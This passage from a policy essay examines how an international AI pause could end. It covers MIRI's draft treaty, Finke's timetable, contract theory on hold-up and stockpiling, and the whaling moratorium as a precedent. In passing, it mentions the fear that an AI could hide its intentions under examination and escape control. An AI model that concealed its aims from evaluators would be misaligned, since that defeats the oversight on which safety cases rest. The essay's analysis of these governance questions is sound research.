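A government that lost patience could withdraw under Article XV if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. It would have to give 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends, and use that time to place its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under Council-approved control or make them permanently unusable. If it later tried to build superintelligence, Article XII would allow the remaining members to sabotage or attack its facilities as a last resort. The draft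 is meant to leave departing members unable to compete, which is the opposite of what Finke wants.

These terms might deter a small country, but they would require the United States or China to surrender the basis of its AI industry to a council that includes its main rival. If it refused, the rest of the world would have to threaten a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The default is therefore strong against a great power that wants to relax the pause while staying in the agreement, but much weaker if that power is prepared to leave.

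### Whether the council is an exit plan

Some supporters of Plan A, which schedules a restart in 2040, object that the MIRI draft has no exit plan. The draft's defenders reply that the council is the exit plan, because it can judge safety cases (structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) once developers can produce credible ones. They think any more specific rule written today would be a pretence, and that people who will know more should make the decision.

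That is a reasonable argument against writing a detailed test now, but the draft only identifies who would decide. It does not require the Council to examine a safety case, answer it by a certain date or explain a refusal. Finke's timetable at least requires the parties to consider conditions after five years. The drafters could add a similar duty without knowing what a good safety case looks like.

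Supporters of Plan A also argue that the draft would make the pause harder to end. They want researchers to study the most powerful models they can safely control, and to use those models to speed up the research. Under the draft, safety researchers would mostly have to work with models near or below today's level, so a convincing safety case might take much longer. Scher and colleagues doubt that early human-level systems would be trustworthy enough to help, or capable enough to solve the problem quickly. If they are right, the restriction would delay safety research less than its critics think. The exemption for safety evaluations could also help, since a research group could ask for a larger run when its work required one, though either government could veto the request.

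Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* inspired the draft, propose a different way to end the ban. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they accept that a ban neither could nor should be permanent. They argue that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to create AI, or somebody would evade the ban. They would use the time to develop biotechnology that makes people far more intelligent, in the hope that these people could build superintelligence safely at the first attempt. The treaty does not mention this plan. A government that signed in the hope of resuming within ten years might find that influential supporters of the agreement wanted to wait for a new generation of scientists.

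### The risk of an indefinite pause

In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that governments would tend to extend a temporary pause by default because nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe. Many supporters of a pause fear that an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination. If governments demanded proof that it was not hiding them, Barnett doubted that developers could supply it within decades, or perhaps even centuries.

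Ending a pause might also become more frightening as time passed. Developers would have more computing power than when they stopped, so AI could improve very suddenly once they were allowed to use it. Governments might respond by extending the pause, which would make the eventual jump larger. People who feared for their jobs or disliked change might join the campaign to keep it. Barnett cites Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011, which became part of a plan to abandon nuclear power. He gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance of restrictions that have no fixed end and delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

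The MIRI draft is especially vulnerable to this argument because the halt would continue without anyone having to extend it. In partial answer, Scher and colleagues want a long halt to be possible. They think that five years might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough, and that leaders could always choose to resume sooner. This last point assumes that the leaders of both countries would choose to resume at the same time.

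A better answer is that the Council does not need proof. The paper's conditions require a record of success and a consensus among experts, which are demanding but much easier to meet than a mathematical guarantee. The Council could also approve a narrow class of systems and still ban the rest, as governments allow laboratory work on nuclear materials but not bomb tests. Barnett's historical examples are consistent with this, since they include several moratoriums that ended quickly. But either government could still insist on proof, and one that was ahead when the pause began, or that feared unemployment more than its rival did, might do so out of self-interest.

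Critics have also replied that countries would abandon a pause long before they accepted the surveillance needed to enforce it forever. Barnett partly agrees, and expects a ban to become very hard to maintain as training gets cheaper. By one of Barnett's estimates, human-level AI might eventually take only about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is the draft's cap. The pause could formally last too long because the Council might never agree to raise the cap, yet still fail in practice if better methods made the cap useless or one of the two governments lost patience and left. A member of the Plan A camp reports that regimes of this kind often break down in the group's war games.

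### Pausing one model at a time

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty instead of a general pause. The treaty would rely on a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. The institutes would set and revise a compute threshold and audit each model above it during development. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the treaty would require states to make its developer pause.

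Nobody would need a single rule for restarting all AI development, but the institutes would still have to judge whether each model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but require a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. They do not explain what happens when the institutes are unsure or disagree. If developers must convince the institutes, they face the problem of proving safety again with every new model. If the institutes must first find an unacceptable risk, development continues by default.

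## What contract theory says about leaving terms open

Finke and MIRI both leave resumption to people who will decide it later. Companies do much the same when they sign a long contract and expect to settle some details as they go. Economists call an agreement an *incomplete contract* if it does not specify what to do in every circumstance, and they have had formal models of such agreements since the 1980s. The models are about power plants, printers and pianists, so they cannot predict how the United States and China would behave. But they help explain how an open question can change what the parties do years before they decide it.

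### Why contracts have gaps

Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, lists the usual explanations for why contracts leave terms open. The parties cannot foresee everything that may happen. Even if they could, there might be too many possibilities to describe. And a court can enforce a term only if it can understand the term and check the facts. A buyer and a seller may both know that a machine is badly made and still have no evidence that would convince a judge. Economists call such facts *observable but not verifiable*.

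Negotiators of a pause would face all these difficulties. They cannot foresee the training methods of the 2030s, and a full list of tests and exceptions for today's methods could take years to negotiate. American and Chinese scientists might also privately agree that a system was safe but have no test that would convince anyone else. In one respect, a pause is harder than the situations economists usually model. In those models, the buyer and seller both learn the truth before they renegotiate, but two governments may still honestly disagree about whether a system is safe, or one may hide what it knows.

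Vague mandates are common in government. Tirole mentions that American utility commissions must set "just and reasonable" rates, and that legislatures' rules allocate votes and vetoes instead of specifying decisions in advance. A council with voting rules but no test for when to end the pause is therefore a familiar kind of institution. Tirole's discussion of patents, however, gives a reason for caution. Governments reward inventors with patents, which create monopolies, although a cash prize would in principle be better. One likely reason is that people do not trust a judge to set the prize, because the judge might be incompetent, neglect to learn the facts or collude with one side. A body created later to decide when the pause ends would have to overcome the same distrust.

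*Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2002) distinguishes two ways a contract can be incomplete. It is *rigid* if the parties' duties do not depend enough on circumstances, and it leaves *discretion* if it does not describe their behaviour in enough detail. Plan A, which would restart AI development in 2040 whatever researchers had learned by then, is rigid. A plan that lets a council raise the cap whenever it likes leaves the council discretion.

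### Control over what the contract omits

When a contract doesn't cover a situation, someone still has to decide what happens. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, call the right to decide a *residual control right*, and argue that owning something means holding this right over it. Their simplest example is a publisher who has ordered a fixed number of copies from a printer and then finds that a second print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't mention a second run, the printer decides whether to do one, because the printer owns the press. The two will probably agree to it, since both can profit, but the printer can demand a larger share of the profit by threatening to refuse.

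In a pause, each country's stock of AI chips plays the role of the press. If the governments can't agree on a resumption rule and the pause lapses, each regains the right to decide how to use its own chips. If the pause continues instead, neither can train a larger model without the other's consent. The default therefore distributes residual control rights, although drafters may treat it as a procedural detail. Finke appears to choose lapse as the default, and MIRI chooses continuation.

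The main danger is *hold-up*, in which one party uses a renegotiation to take the gains from an investment the other has already made. Oliver Hart illustrates it in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), the published version of his Nobel lecture, with a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. The two sign a long-term contract but cannot list every impurity that might matter. Ten years later, the plant needs low-ash coal, but the contract allows the mine to supply high-ash coal. The mine's owner can demand a high price for switching because the plant cannot cheaply get coal from anywhere else. The plant's owners can expect this, so they may instead build at an equal distance from several mines, even if they then pay more for transport.

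Grossman and Hart assume that the parties always reach an efficient bargain in the end, because both know the facts and either can pay the other. The loss comes earlier, when they choose investments that protect them from each other. The plant's owners could avoid hold-up by buying the mine, but then the mine's manager would need their permission to try a new idea and would have less reason to look for one.

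A government that stops its AI industry before it knows the resumption rule is much like the power plant. By the time bargaining over resumption begins, it has already taken the losses from stopping, and its researchers may have moved to other work. A duty to negotiate in good faith would offer little protection. Tirole recalls that a 1988 model by Hart and John Moore assumes a court cannot find out who was at fault when a trade fails to take place. If a council failed to agree on a rule, each government could likewise blame the other's demands.

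### How a default can reward stockpiling

An invented example shows how the default affects what governments do during the pause. Countries A and B have paused AI development and are about to bargain over resumption. If they agree, resumption will be worth 20 in total, which they can divide as they like. As is standard in these models, they split equally the gain over what they would get under the default outcome.

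Suppose that the pause lapses if A and B do not agree, and that a race follows. The race is worth 4 to A, which is ahead, and −2 to B, for a total of 2. An agreement is worth 20 in total, so it gains them 18. They split this gain equally, so A gets 4 + 9 = 13 and B gets −2 + 9 = 7.

Now suppose A spends 2 on extra chips before the talks. The chips add nothing to the value of an agreed resumption, but they improve A's position in a race, which becomes worth 8 to A and −6 to B. An agreement still gains the two countries 18 over a race, so A ends with 17 and B with 3. After paying for the chips, A has 15, 2 more than it would have had without them, but the two countries together have 2 less.

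If the pause instead continues by default, and a continued pause is worth 0 to each country, each gets 10. A's extra chips would go unused if the talks failed, so they do not improve its share, and A loses the 2 it spent.

| Default outcome | Does A buy chips? | Default's value to A and B | Shares after bargaining | A's result after paying for chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | No | 4 and −2 | 13 and 7 | 13 |
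| Lapse | Yes | 8 and −6 | 17 and 3 | 15 |
| Continuation | No | 0 and 0 | 10 and 10 | 10 |
| Continuation | Yes | 0 and 0 | 10 and 10 | 8 |

In general, if the default is worth *a* to A and *b* to B, A's share is

*a* + (20 − *a* − *b*)/2 = 10 + (*a* − *b*)/2.

Only the difference between *a* and *b* affects the shares. A gains from any purchase that widens the difference by more than twice its cost, whether it helps A or hurts B. If larger stocks of chips made the race more dangerous for both countries and cut its value to each by 3, the shares would still be 13 and 7. A government certain of reaching agreement would have no bargaining reason to avoid that danger.

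B would probably respond. If B could cancel A's advantage by also spending 2, the shares would return to 13 and 7, and the countries would have 11 and 5 left after paying for their chips. Both would be worse off than if neither had bought any, but B would rather have 5 than 3. B might also foresee this and stay out of the pause. If stopping its companies costs B 6, it will join if it expects to get 7 but not if it expects 5.

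Chips would probably accumulate even without this incentive, which is one reason Barnett feared a sudden jump at the end of a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate, calls this problem a *compute overhang*. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in that debate, also expected intense conflict among the pausing countries over when to lift it. The example connects the two fears, because each side has a reason to enlarge the overhang if owning more chips would help it in that conflict.

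Hart points out that the parties can avoid such distortions if they can write the investment itself into the contract. Inspectors can count chips, so a pause that lapses by default could limit how many each country holds. But a government could still build power stations, train engineers or work secretly on better training methods.

A pause that continues by default removes the incentive to buy chips only if the countries expect it to hold. If A can credibly threaten to leave, failed talks lead back to the race, whatever the treaty provides, and A again has a reason to buy chips. MIRI's requirement that a departing country surrender its large clusters is meant to prevent this. Whether a great power would obey that requirement therefore affects bargaining even if no country ever leaves.

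### What climate treaties suggest about timing

Governments also prepare for renegotiations of climate treaties. In *Climate Contracts* (2012), the economist Bård Harstad models countries that agree on emissions but cannot write their investments in clean technology into the treaty. A country with good technology can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will ask it for deeper cuts next time. Countries expect this, so they invest too little as the treaty nears its end. Harstad finds that short agreements can be worse than none, because each new round of talks discourages investment.

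Safety research could suffer in the same way. In the invented example, suppose A could spend 3 on research that raised the value of an agreed resumption from 20 to 24. The research is worth more than it costs, but B would get half of the extra 4 in the bargaining, so A would gain only 2 and end up 1 worse off. This is true under either default. Making the pause continue by default removes the reward for stockpiling but does not give A enough reason to pay for research that helps both countries. If they split the cost equally, each would gain 0.5 overall.

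Harstad's remedy is a longer treaty or more demanding limits. If the countries can renegotiate, they should start with limits stricter than they eventually want. A country with poor technology would suffer most if the talks failed, so every country has a reason to invest before the talks begin. A strict pause that continues by default might have a similar effect if good safety research persuaded the more cautious government to relax it. It would not have that effect on a government that opposed resumption for other reasons.

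Finke's timetable tends to have the opposite effect, because a country that expected a race if the talks failed would have reason to stockpile before each round. Extensions longer than two years would mean fewer rounds, but a badly chosen cap would also stay in force longer.

Renegotiation may have one advantage, which is that the prospect of it can encourage countries to join a treaty. In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (2016), Marco Battaglini and Harstad ask why countries would join a climate treaty when they could stay out and benefit from everyone else's efforts. In their model, only a large group commits to a long treaty, while a small group signs a short one and soon faces hold-up again. A country may therefore join because its absence would leave the others with a short and ineffective treaty. This is less helpful for an AI pause, which depends mainly on two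 governments, because there would probably be no pause at all if either stayed out.

### A veto over a worthwhile change

A pause that continues by default has a different fault, which is that one party can block a resumption that would bring a net gain. Suppose the only feasible resumption is worth 12 to A and −1 to B, while continuing the pause is worth 0 to both. The net gain from resuming would be 11, and if A could pay B 6.5, each would gain 5.5. Without compensation, B would lose 1 by agreeing, so it blocks resumption.

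Compensation can fail even when a deal would leave both sides better off. In Hart's example from company finance, a manager's equipment will earn $100 next year, but the manager owes an investor $80 now and has only $40. The investor can seize the equipment and sell it for $60. Both would do better if the manager kept it and paid the investor out of next year's earnings, but nothing would force the manager to pay once the money arrived. The investor therefore sells, and $40 of value is lost.

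B would have a similar reason to doubt A. A could promise B a share of the profits from advanced AI, but by the time the profits arrived, A might be too strong for B to collect. Governments also lack good ways to pay each other. Maggi (2011), in *Trade Agreements as Incomplete Contracts*, notes that a government in the World Trade Organization typically gets compensation by raising its own tariffs, which is wasteful. If B's real fear was military inferiority, money might not be enough.

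Investors in start-ups use a partial remedy. In contracts that Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg studied, founders keep more control while the company does well, and the investor may take over if the company's earnings or net worth fall below a stated level. A treaty could similarly give each government a veto over new caps for the first five years, say, and then require the support of several other members to block one. The drafters would need only a date or another event that everyone can verify. But B would know that it was giving up protection, and would want something in return when it signed.

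### Whether the parties could write around their ignorance

Some economists doubt that people must leave terms open just because they cannot describe the future. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) note that the usual models assume people invest sensibly beforehand, which requires them to estimate what they stand to gain or lose. But people who can do this could write a contract about gains and losses, and fill in the physical details once they know them.

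Hart explains how this might work for the coal mine. The manager announces the cost of supplying clean coal, and the power plant pays a price based on that announcement. If the plant's owner thinks the manager has exaggerated, the owner can challenge the announcement by naming a lower cost. The manager then pays a large fine to a third party and is offered a price halfway between the two figures. If the manager accepts this price, which is below the announced cost, the announcement must have been a lie, and the plant receives the fine. If the manager refuses, the plant must pay a fine too. The manager therefore does best by telling the truth from the start, in which case nobody pays a fine.

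By analogy, the drafters of a pause could agree now on how much risk they would accept and how to share the benefits, without describing the evidence. A government that announced a false estimate of the risk would face a challenge and a fine. This would demand far too much in practice, because both sides would have to know the true risk by the time they used the procedure, and AI experts may still disagree about it then. Somebody would also have to be able to collect a very large fine from a great power.

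Renegotiation can also reduce a promised share. Tirole considers a research unit whose customer has promised it, say, 70 per cent of the value of an invention. The customer can reject the invention as useless and then offer to buy it under a new contract. If they split the gains equally, the unit gets only 50 per cent. A government that had been promised a large share of the benefits of resumption could face the same tactic.

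Hart and Moore replied to Maskin and Tirole in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model that gives the older theory a rigorous basis. As Hart later described it, the model assumes that the parties are indifferent to risk, cannot use third parties and can always renegotiate. Hart admits he is uncomfortable with these assumptions. His more practical objection is that he knew of no real contract that used such a procedure, 18 years after Maskin and Tirole's paper. He concludes that people are not as rational as the models assume.

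That is a good reason not to put an elaborate game of challenges into a treaty. But Maskin and Tirole are right that people can know what they want from a test before they can describe the test. Negotiators could write down the dangers that a resumption rule must address, as Finke suggests, and how much risk they would tolerate.

### Formal and real authority

A government that keeps a veto may still lose control of the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a superior and a subordinate both try to learn which of several projects is best. The superior can always overrule the subordinate, but a superior who has learned nothing will approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, for fear of choosing something worse.

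Suppose, with invented figures, that the superior has a 20 per cent chance of becoming informed and the subordinate an 80 per cent chance. They carry out the superior's favourite project 20 per cent of the time, the subordinate's 64 per cent of the time, and no project in the remaining 16 per cent, when neither is informed.

The staff of a later body would test models every day and know far more about them than the ministers who voted on their proposals. MIRI's Director-General could therefore have more influence over the cap than the post's formal powers provide, and so could anyone with influence over the Director-General. Under Finke's timetable, governments might have little time to study the organisation's conditions. Aghion and Tirole find that urgency also shifts real authority to the subordinate. Their result depends on the two sides having reasonably similar aims. Ministers who suspected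 the staff of favouring the other country might reject a proposal without understanding it.

A subordinate gains still more real authority if several superiors must all agree before they can intervene. Drafters could use this to make deadlock less likely, by letting a new cap proposed by the technical body take effect unless the United States and China both rejected it. The staff would then decide whenever the two governments disagreed. They might also work harder on their proposals, since in the model subordinates show more initiative when they expect less interference. MIRI's draft instead lets either government block a proposal. But requiring both to reject it would make capturing the staff more rewarding, because whoever controlled them would usually control the cap.

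### Writing the rule now or delegating it

The strongest theoretical reason to write the rule before the pause starts is that the parties do not yet know whom it will favour. In the example where resumption is worth 12 to one country and −1 to the other, if each has an even chance of being the one that gains, each expects to gain 5.5. Both would therefore sign a rule requiring resumption in those circumstances. Once they know that A will get the 12, B will refuse to sign. A later body would have to seek B's agreement at that point.

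This argument is weaker when the parties can already predict whom the rules will favor. In Finke's scenario the United States starts ahead, so both governments can guess who would gain from an early restart. They know less about who will be ahead in ten years, so the argument is stronger for a long pause than for a short one.

The case for delegation is that a rule written without enough knowledge may be wrong, as a pretraining limit from 2023 would have been. It may also be hard to correct, because a government that benefits from the mistake can block a change, just as B blocks resumption.

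Delegation helps only if the later body learns enough to make better decisions than the drafters could. Maggi and Robert Staiger have modelled whether governments should let a trade court fill the gaps in an agreement. In their model, governments should leave gaps and give the court a mandate to fill them if it will have accurate information. If its information will be poor, they should write a vague or rigid agreement and forbid the court to complete it. They should never let the court set aside an obligation that the agreement states clearly. For an AI pause, good information may not be enough to make delegation work, because the members of the later body may represent the governments in dispute, whereas a trade court is supposed to be neutral.

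Writing only part of the rule also has a drawback. According to *More is Less*, a term that covers one event can become a reference point when the parties bargain about others and make that bargaining harder. For example, if a treaty allowed medical AI to resume after a particular test, companies might insist that the same test was good enough for everything else.

The parties can still settle some questions and leave others open. *Agreeing Now to Agree Later* (Hart and Moore, 2004) treats a contract as a list of the outcomes that the parties will be free to consider later. A contract is tight if the list is short and loose if it is long. In the paper's example, a buyer must invest in advance to use an input worth 20, and the seller's cost will turn out to be 10 or 16 with equal probability. If they fix the price at 10, they trade only when the cost is 10, and the buyer expects to gain 5,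 not counting the cost of the investment. If they allow any price from 10 to 16, they always trade, and their expected total gain rises from 5 to 7. But the seller can then bargain for a price of 15 even when the cost is 10, so the buyer expects to gain only 4.5. A buyer whose investment costs 4.8 will therefore invest under the tight contract but not under the loose one.

Hart and Moore conclude that parties should leave open only what is truly uncertain and that, roughly speaking, fixing the price matters more than fixing the quality. One side's gain from a different price is the other's loss, while both have some interest in getting the quality right. In an AI pause, limits on the chips each country may hold and the computation it may use after resumption are more like price, and the parties could settle them at the start. The evidence needed to show that a system is safe is more like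 quality. A later body could decide that with less haggling, provided both governments feared unsafe AI more than they feared each other.

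## Whaling: a moratorium whose scientific rule was written but never applied

The governments behind an AI pause could settle most of its terms at the start and leave only the evidence of safety to later experts. Whaling governments did something similar. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted to stop commercial whaling, and its scientists then developed a method for calculating how many whales people could safely kill. The Commission accepted the method in 1994 but has never applied it, and its commercial catch limits are still zero.

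The Commission was more than three decades old when it adopted the moratorium in 1982. It already had members, voting rules and a Scientific Committee, and only the rule for resuming whaling still had to be written. A new organisation for AI would start with much less in place.

### The vote of 1982 and its default

Whalers killed about 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, including nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). The International Whaling Commission's *Statement issued at the conclusion of the special Commissioners' meeting* (2002) gave two reasons for the moratorium. Scientists lacked the information that the existing method for setting catch limits required, and governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all, which better science could not resolve.

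The Commission voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to add paragraph 10(e) to its Schedule, the binding annex that contains the catch limits. The paragraph appears in *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* and provides that commercial limits from the 1985/86 season onwards "shall be zero". The Commission would keep the provision under review, "based upon the best scientific advice", and by 1990 at the latest would assess its effects on whale stocks and consider other limits.

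Any change to the Schedule needs three-quarters of the votes cast for or against. The moratorium needed 24 votes out of 32 and got 25. The same threshold has protected it since, because the limits stay at zero until supporters of whaling outnumber opponents by three to one. Hansard's *International whaling conference* (1985) records a British minister telling Parliament that the zero limits were "of indefinite duration". The Commission only had to consider changing the limits by 1990. Scientists were still developing their method when that date passed, and the moratorium continued.

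Bargaining is different when a limit expires and must be renewed by vote. Indigenous hunters in Alaska and the Russian far east depend on temporary quotas, so they can no longer hunt legally if the Commission does nothing. In 2002 a proposal to renew their quota for bowhead whales won 32 votes to 11, one vote short of the three-quarters it needed, although the scientists agreed that the stock could sustain the hunt. Some opponents said that four Japanese coastal villages should have a quota too, according to the International Whaling Commission's *2002 Special Meeting* (2002). That October the Commission renewed the bowhead quota by consensus and rejected Japan's request by 19 votes to 16. Japan's allies could threaten the bowhead hunt because its quota needed a fresh vote, but they could not threaten the moratorium in this way because it did not expire.

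### How the procedure calculates a safe catch

The scientists' method is the Revised Management Procedure (RMP). At its centre is a formula, the catch limit algorithm, that needs only a record of past catches and some estimates of how many whales there are, which come from counting whales at sea. Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006), in *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm*, set out the steps. The algorithm first reconstructs the history of a stock with a simple model:

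Pₜ₊₁ = Pₜ − Cₜ + 1.4184 μ Pₜ (1 − (Pₜ/P₀)²).

Pₜ is the number of whales at the start of year t, Cₜ is that year's catch, P₀ is the number before whaling began, and μ represents how fast the stock can grow. Growth slows as the population approaches its original size.

If scientists knew all these numbers exactly, the catch limit would be

L = 3μ (D − 0.54) P,

where P is the present population and D is that population as a share of the original one. If D is 0.54 or less, the limit is zero.

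A hypothetical stock that once had 25,000 whales and has a μ of 0.02 would have a limit of 312 with 20,000 whales left (D = 0.8) and 54 with 15,000 left (D = 0.6). The limit falls by more than four-fifths when the population is one-quarter smaller, and whaling stops when 13,500 whales are left.

In practice nobody knows the growth rate or the original population, and surveys may be biased. The algorithm therefore calculates a range of possible limits from all the plausible values, giving more weight to those that fit the surveys. It sets the catch limit at a fixed point in that range, and a lower point means a more cautious limit. It also treats the surveys as much less precise than they appear, so one high count cannot raise the limit by much.

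A proper trial on real whales would take a century, so the scientists tested the algorithm on computer-simulated populations. The program tracked the true number of whales but gave the algorithm only error-prone surveys and the catch records. It subtracted the catch the algorithm allowed, moved forward a year, and repeated this for 100 years.

Many of the trials deliberately tested the algorithm with bad data or under harsh conditions. In some, the surveys overestimated the population by half, or the historical records included only half of the whales killed. In others, a disaster halved the population every 50 years on average, or the ocean gradually lost half its capacity to support whales. Managers could choose how cautious to make the algorithm. In the standard trial, the three usual settings left the typical stock at 60, 66 or 72 per cent of its original size after a century, and the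 Commission preferred the setting that left 72 per cent.

Unlike AI experts, whale scientists agreed on what failure would look like. A procedure failed if the simulated population fell too far. Negotiators of an AI pause have no equivalent model of how an advanced system might escape control, so they could not run a thousand simulated centuries to test whether a resumption rule was safe.

### Acceptance without use

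The Scientific Committee recommended the procedure unanimously in 1993, as the US National Marine Fisheries Service noted, but the Commission declined to adopt it at its meeting in Kyoto. Philip Hammond, a British scientist, resigned as the committee's chairman and asked in his letter what the point was of a committee whose unanimous recommendations "are treated with contempt". The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'* reported his view that the Commission's reasons were political and had nothing to do with science. Hammond also pointed out that adopting the procedure would not have ended the moratorium, since the Commission still had to discuss humane killing and international observers.

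After the Kyoto meeting, a British minister told the House of Commons that keeping the moratorium had been "the prime purpose" of Britain and its allies, and that their preconditions for ending it remained unmet (Hansard, 1993). *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a letter the newspaper printed in reply to Hammond, asked whether he expected a minority of whaling nations to dominate the Commission. The writer also doubted that computer simulations had settled the matter for anyone outside the committee. That doubt was fair in 1993, but the United States then ran its own scientific review, and by 1994 the committee was satisfied that it had dealt with every concern arising from that review.

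The Commission accepted the procedure in its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994), but reaffirmed that nobody should use the procedure until a wider Revised Management Scheme was in the Schedule. That scheme had to include effective inspection and observation, and arrangements to keep total catches within the limits. Governments therefore needed another three-quarters majority before they could use the procedure.

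They had a good reason to want inspectors, since a safe catch limit doesn't protect whales if fleets ignore it. The Commission had just learned that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including blue, humpback and right whales. But the condition also meant that governments opposed to all whaling could withhold agreement on inspection once the scientific argument was over.

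### Twelve years of talks on inspection

The talks lasted from 1994 to 2006. Delegates disagreed about how many international observers to put on ships, how to track vessels, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who would pay. The International Whaling Commission's published history, *The 'moratorium'*, describes a long series of working groups that made progress on details without reaching an agreement.

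In 2004 the Commission's chair, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, proposed a package that included inspectors and observers on boats where practical, and national DNA registers open to outside checks. For an initial period of perhaps five years, commercial whaling would be allowed only in waters under national jurisdiction. Paragraph 10(e) would stop applying on a specified day.

Some governments found the safeguards too weak or disliked the way Fischer proposed to share the costs. Others objected to any link between adopting the scheme and lifting the moratorium. Delegates could have bargained over observers and costs, but the objection to the link left little to bargain about, because a whaling country had no reason to accept expensive inspection of a hunt that would remain illegal.

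Japan put its own version to a vote in 2005. It got 23 votes in favour and 29 against, with 5 abstentions. It needed 39 of the 52 votes cast for or against. The members then voted 25 to 3 to keep talking, with 28 abstaining. In 2006 the working group confirmed that the discussions were at an impasse and recommended no further collective work.

### Governments that hunted anyway

The moratorium never bound every government, because one that objects to a change in the Schedule within the time allowed is exempt from it. Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union objected in 1982. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993, when it allowed its fleet to kill 296 minke whales, 160 of them for commerce and the rest for research.

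Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Japan then hunted under a clause of the convention that lets governments issue permits for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's Antarctic programme, finding that the scientific aims did not justify the number of whales killed.

Iceland, which had not objected in 1982, left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to paragraph 10(e). The members accepted the reservation by 19 votes to 18. Iceland promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while the talks on the management scheme were making progress. If the members completed the scheme, they would have to lift the moratorium within a reasonable time. The talks reached their impasse in 2006, and Iceland resumed whaling the same year.

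Under paragraph 10(e), a deadlock kept the ban in place. Iceland's reservation in effect set the opposite default for Iceland, releasing it from the ban if there was a deadlock. Opponents of whaling could therefore stall only by accepting an Icelandic hunt, which they evidently preferred to lifting the ban for everyone.

### Recruiting votes

Any country can join the Commission by adhering to the convention, even if it has no coast or has never hunted whales. Supporters and opponents of whaling could therefore both gain votes by recruiting new members, and the opponents did so first. The Commission had fewer than 20 members in the mid-1970s, and 37 governments took part in the 1982 vote. The California Coastal Commission (2010) describes the moratorium as the culmination of a global campaign that gained enough votes to pass it.

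Support for whaling later grew. Japan's 2005 proposal received 23 votes, and in 2006 governments voted 33 to 32 for a declaration that called the moratorium "no longer necessary". Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*, a statement by campaigners, called it the whaling camp's first majority in a quarter of a century. The commission's membership grew from 49 in 2002 to 89 in 2026.

In 2001 Masayuki Komatsu, a senior official at Japan's Fisheries Agency, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that Japan lacked military power and had to rely on diplomacy and development aid to gain appreciation of its position. The Fisheries Agency denied that it bought votes.

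Antigua and Barbuda, which has never had a commercial whaling industry, proposed resolutions in favour of whaling in 2022, 2024 and 2026. Its representatives have acknowledged the country's longstanding diplomatic relationship with Japan, according to Gilkes's *Whose Whales?* (2026). A Humane Society representative told Digital Journal in 2024 that votes on such resolutions demonstrate Japan's continuing influence. A national poll found that 64 per cent of residents oppose commercial whaling and that more than two-thirds did not know their government supported it, according to ORCA's *Whales at a Crossroads* (2026). Both ORCA and the Humane Society are charities that campaign for whales.

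None of this proves that aid changed a particular vote. Japan might give more aid to governments that already agree with it, and small fishing nations may have their own reasons to dislike foreign bans on using the sea. A good test would check whether a country's aid rose after it joined or changed sides, compared with similar countries that did neither.

Even successful recruitment of new members could achieve little, because the three-quarters rule makes new votes much more useful for blocking a change than for passing one. If all 89 members voted, 67 would have to support a change and 23 could stop it. Both camps have had a blocking minority for decades. Opponents of whaling have repeatedly failed to create a sanctuary in the South Atlantic, and in 2024 they fell just short of three-quarters, as OceanCare's *IWC meeting strengthens whaling moratorium* reports. Recruitment probably did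 more to prolong the deadlock than to give either camp control.

### The failed compromise and Japan's exit

In 2010 the Commission's chair and vice-chair tried to set the principle aside. They proposed ten years of limited whaling under the Commission's control while members kept discussing their disagreements. The whaling countries would kill fewer whales than they were at the time, and in return the Commission would approve their hunts. The chair and vice-chair identified the size of the catches and international trade as the hardest questions (International Whaling Commission, 2010).

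The members failed to agree at their meeting in Agadir, Morocco. Japan said the main obstacle was the demand that it end its Antarctic hunt. Some conservationists also criticized the plan. Holt, a marine biologist who had worked to end commercial whaling, dismissed everything in it as window-dressing except the new catch limits and related changes to the Schedule.

Japan made a last attempt in 2018, at Florianópolis in Brazil. It drafted a resolution to establish a Sustainable Whaling Committee and also wanted to make the Schedule easier to change. The proposal lost by 41 votes to 27. Members instead voted 40 to 27 to adopt the Florianópolis Declaration, which reaffirmed the importance of the moratorium.

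On 26 December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the Commission. Its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and its fleet began commercial whaling in Japan's own waters the next day. Japan also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, a concession it had refused to make in 2010. Opponents of whaling therefore got that concession through deadlock, but they lost whatever control the Commission had over the hunt off Japan.

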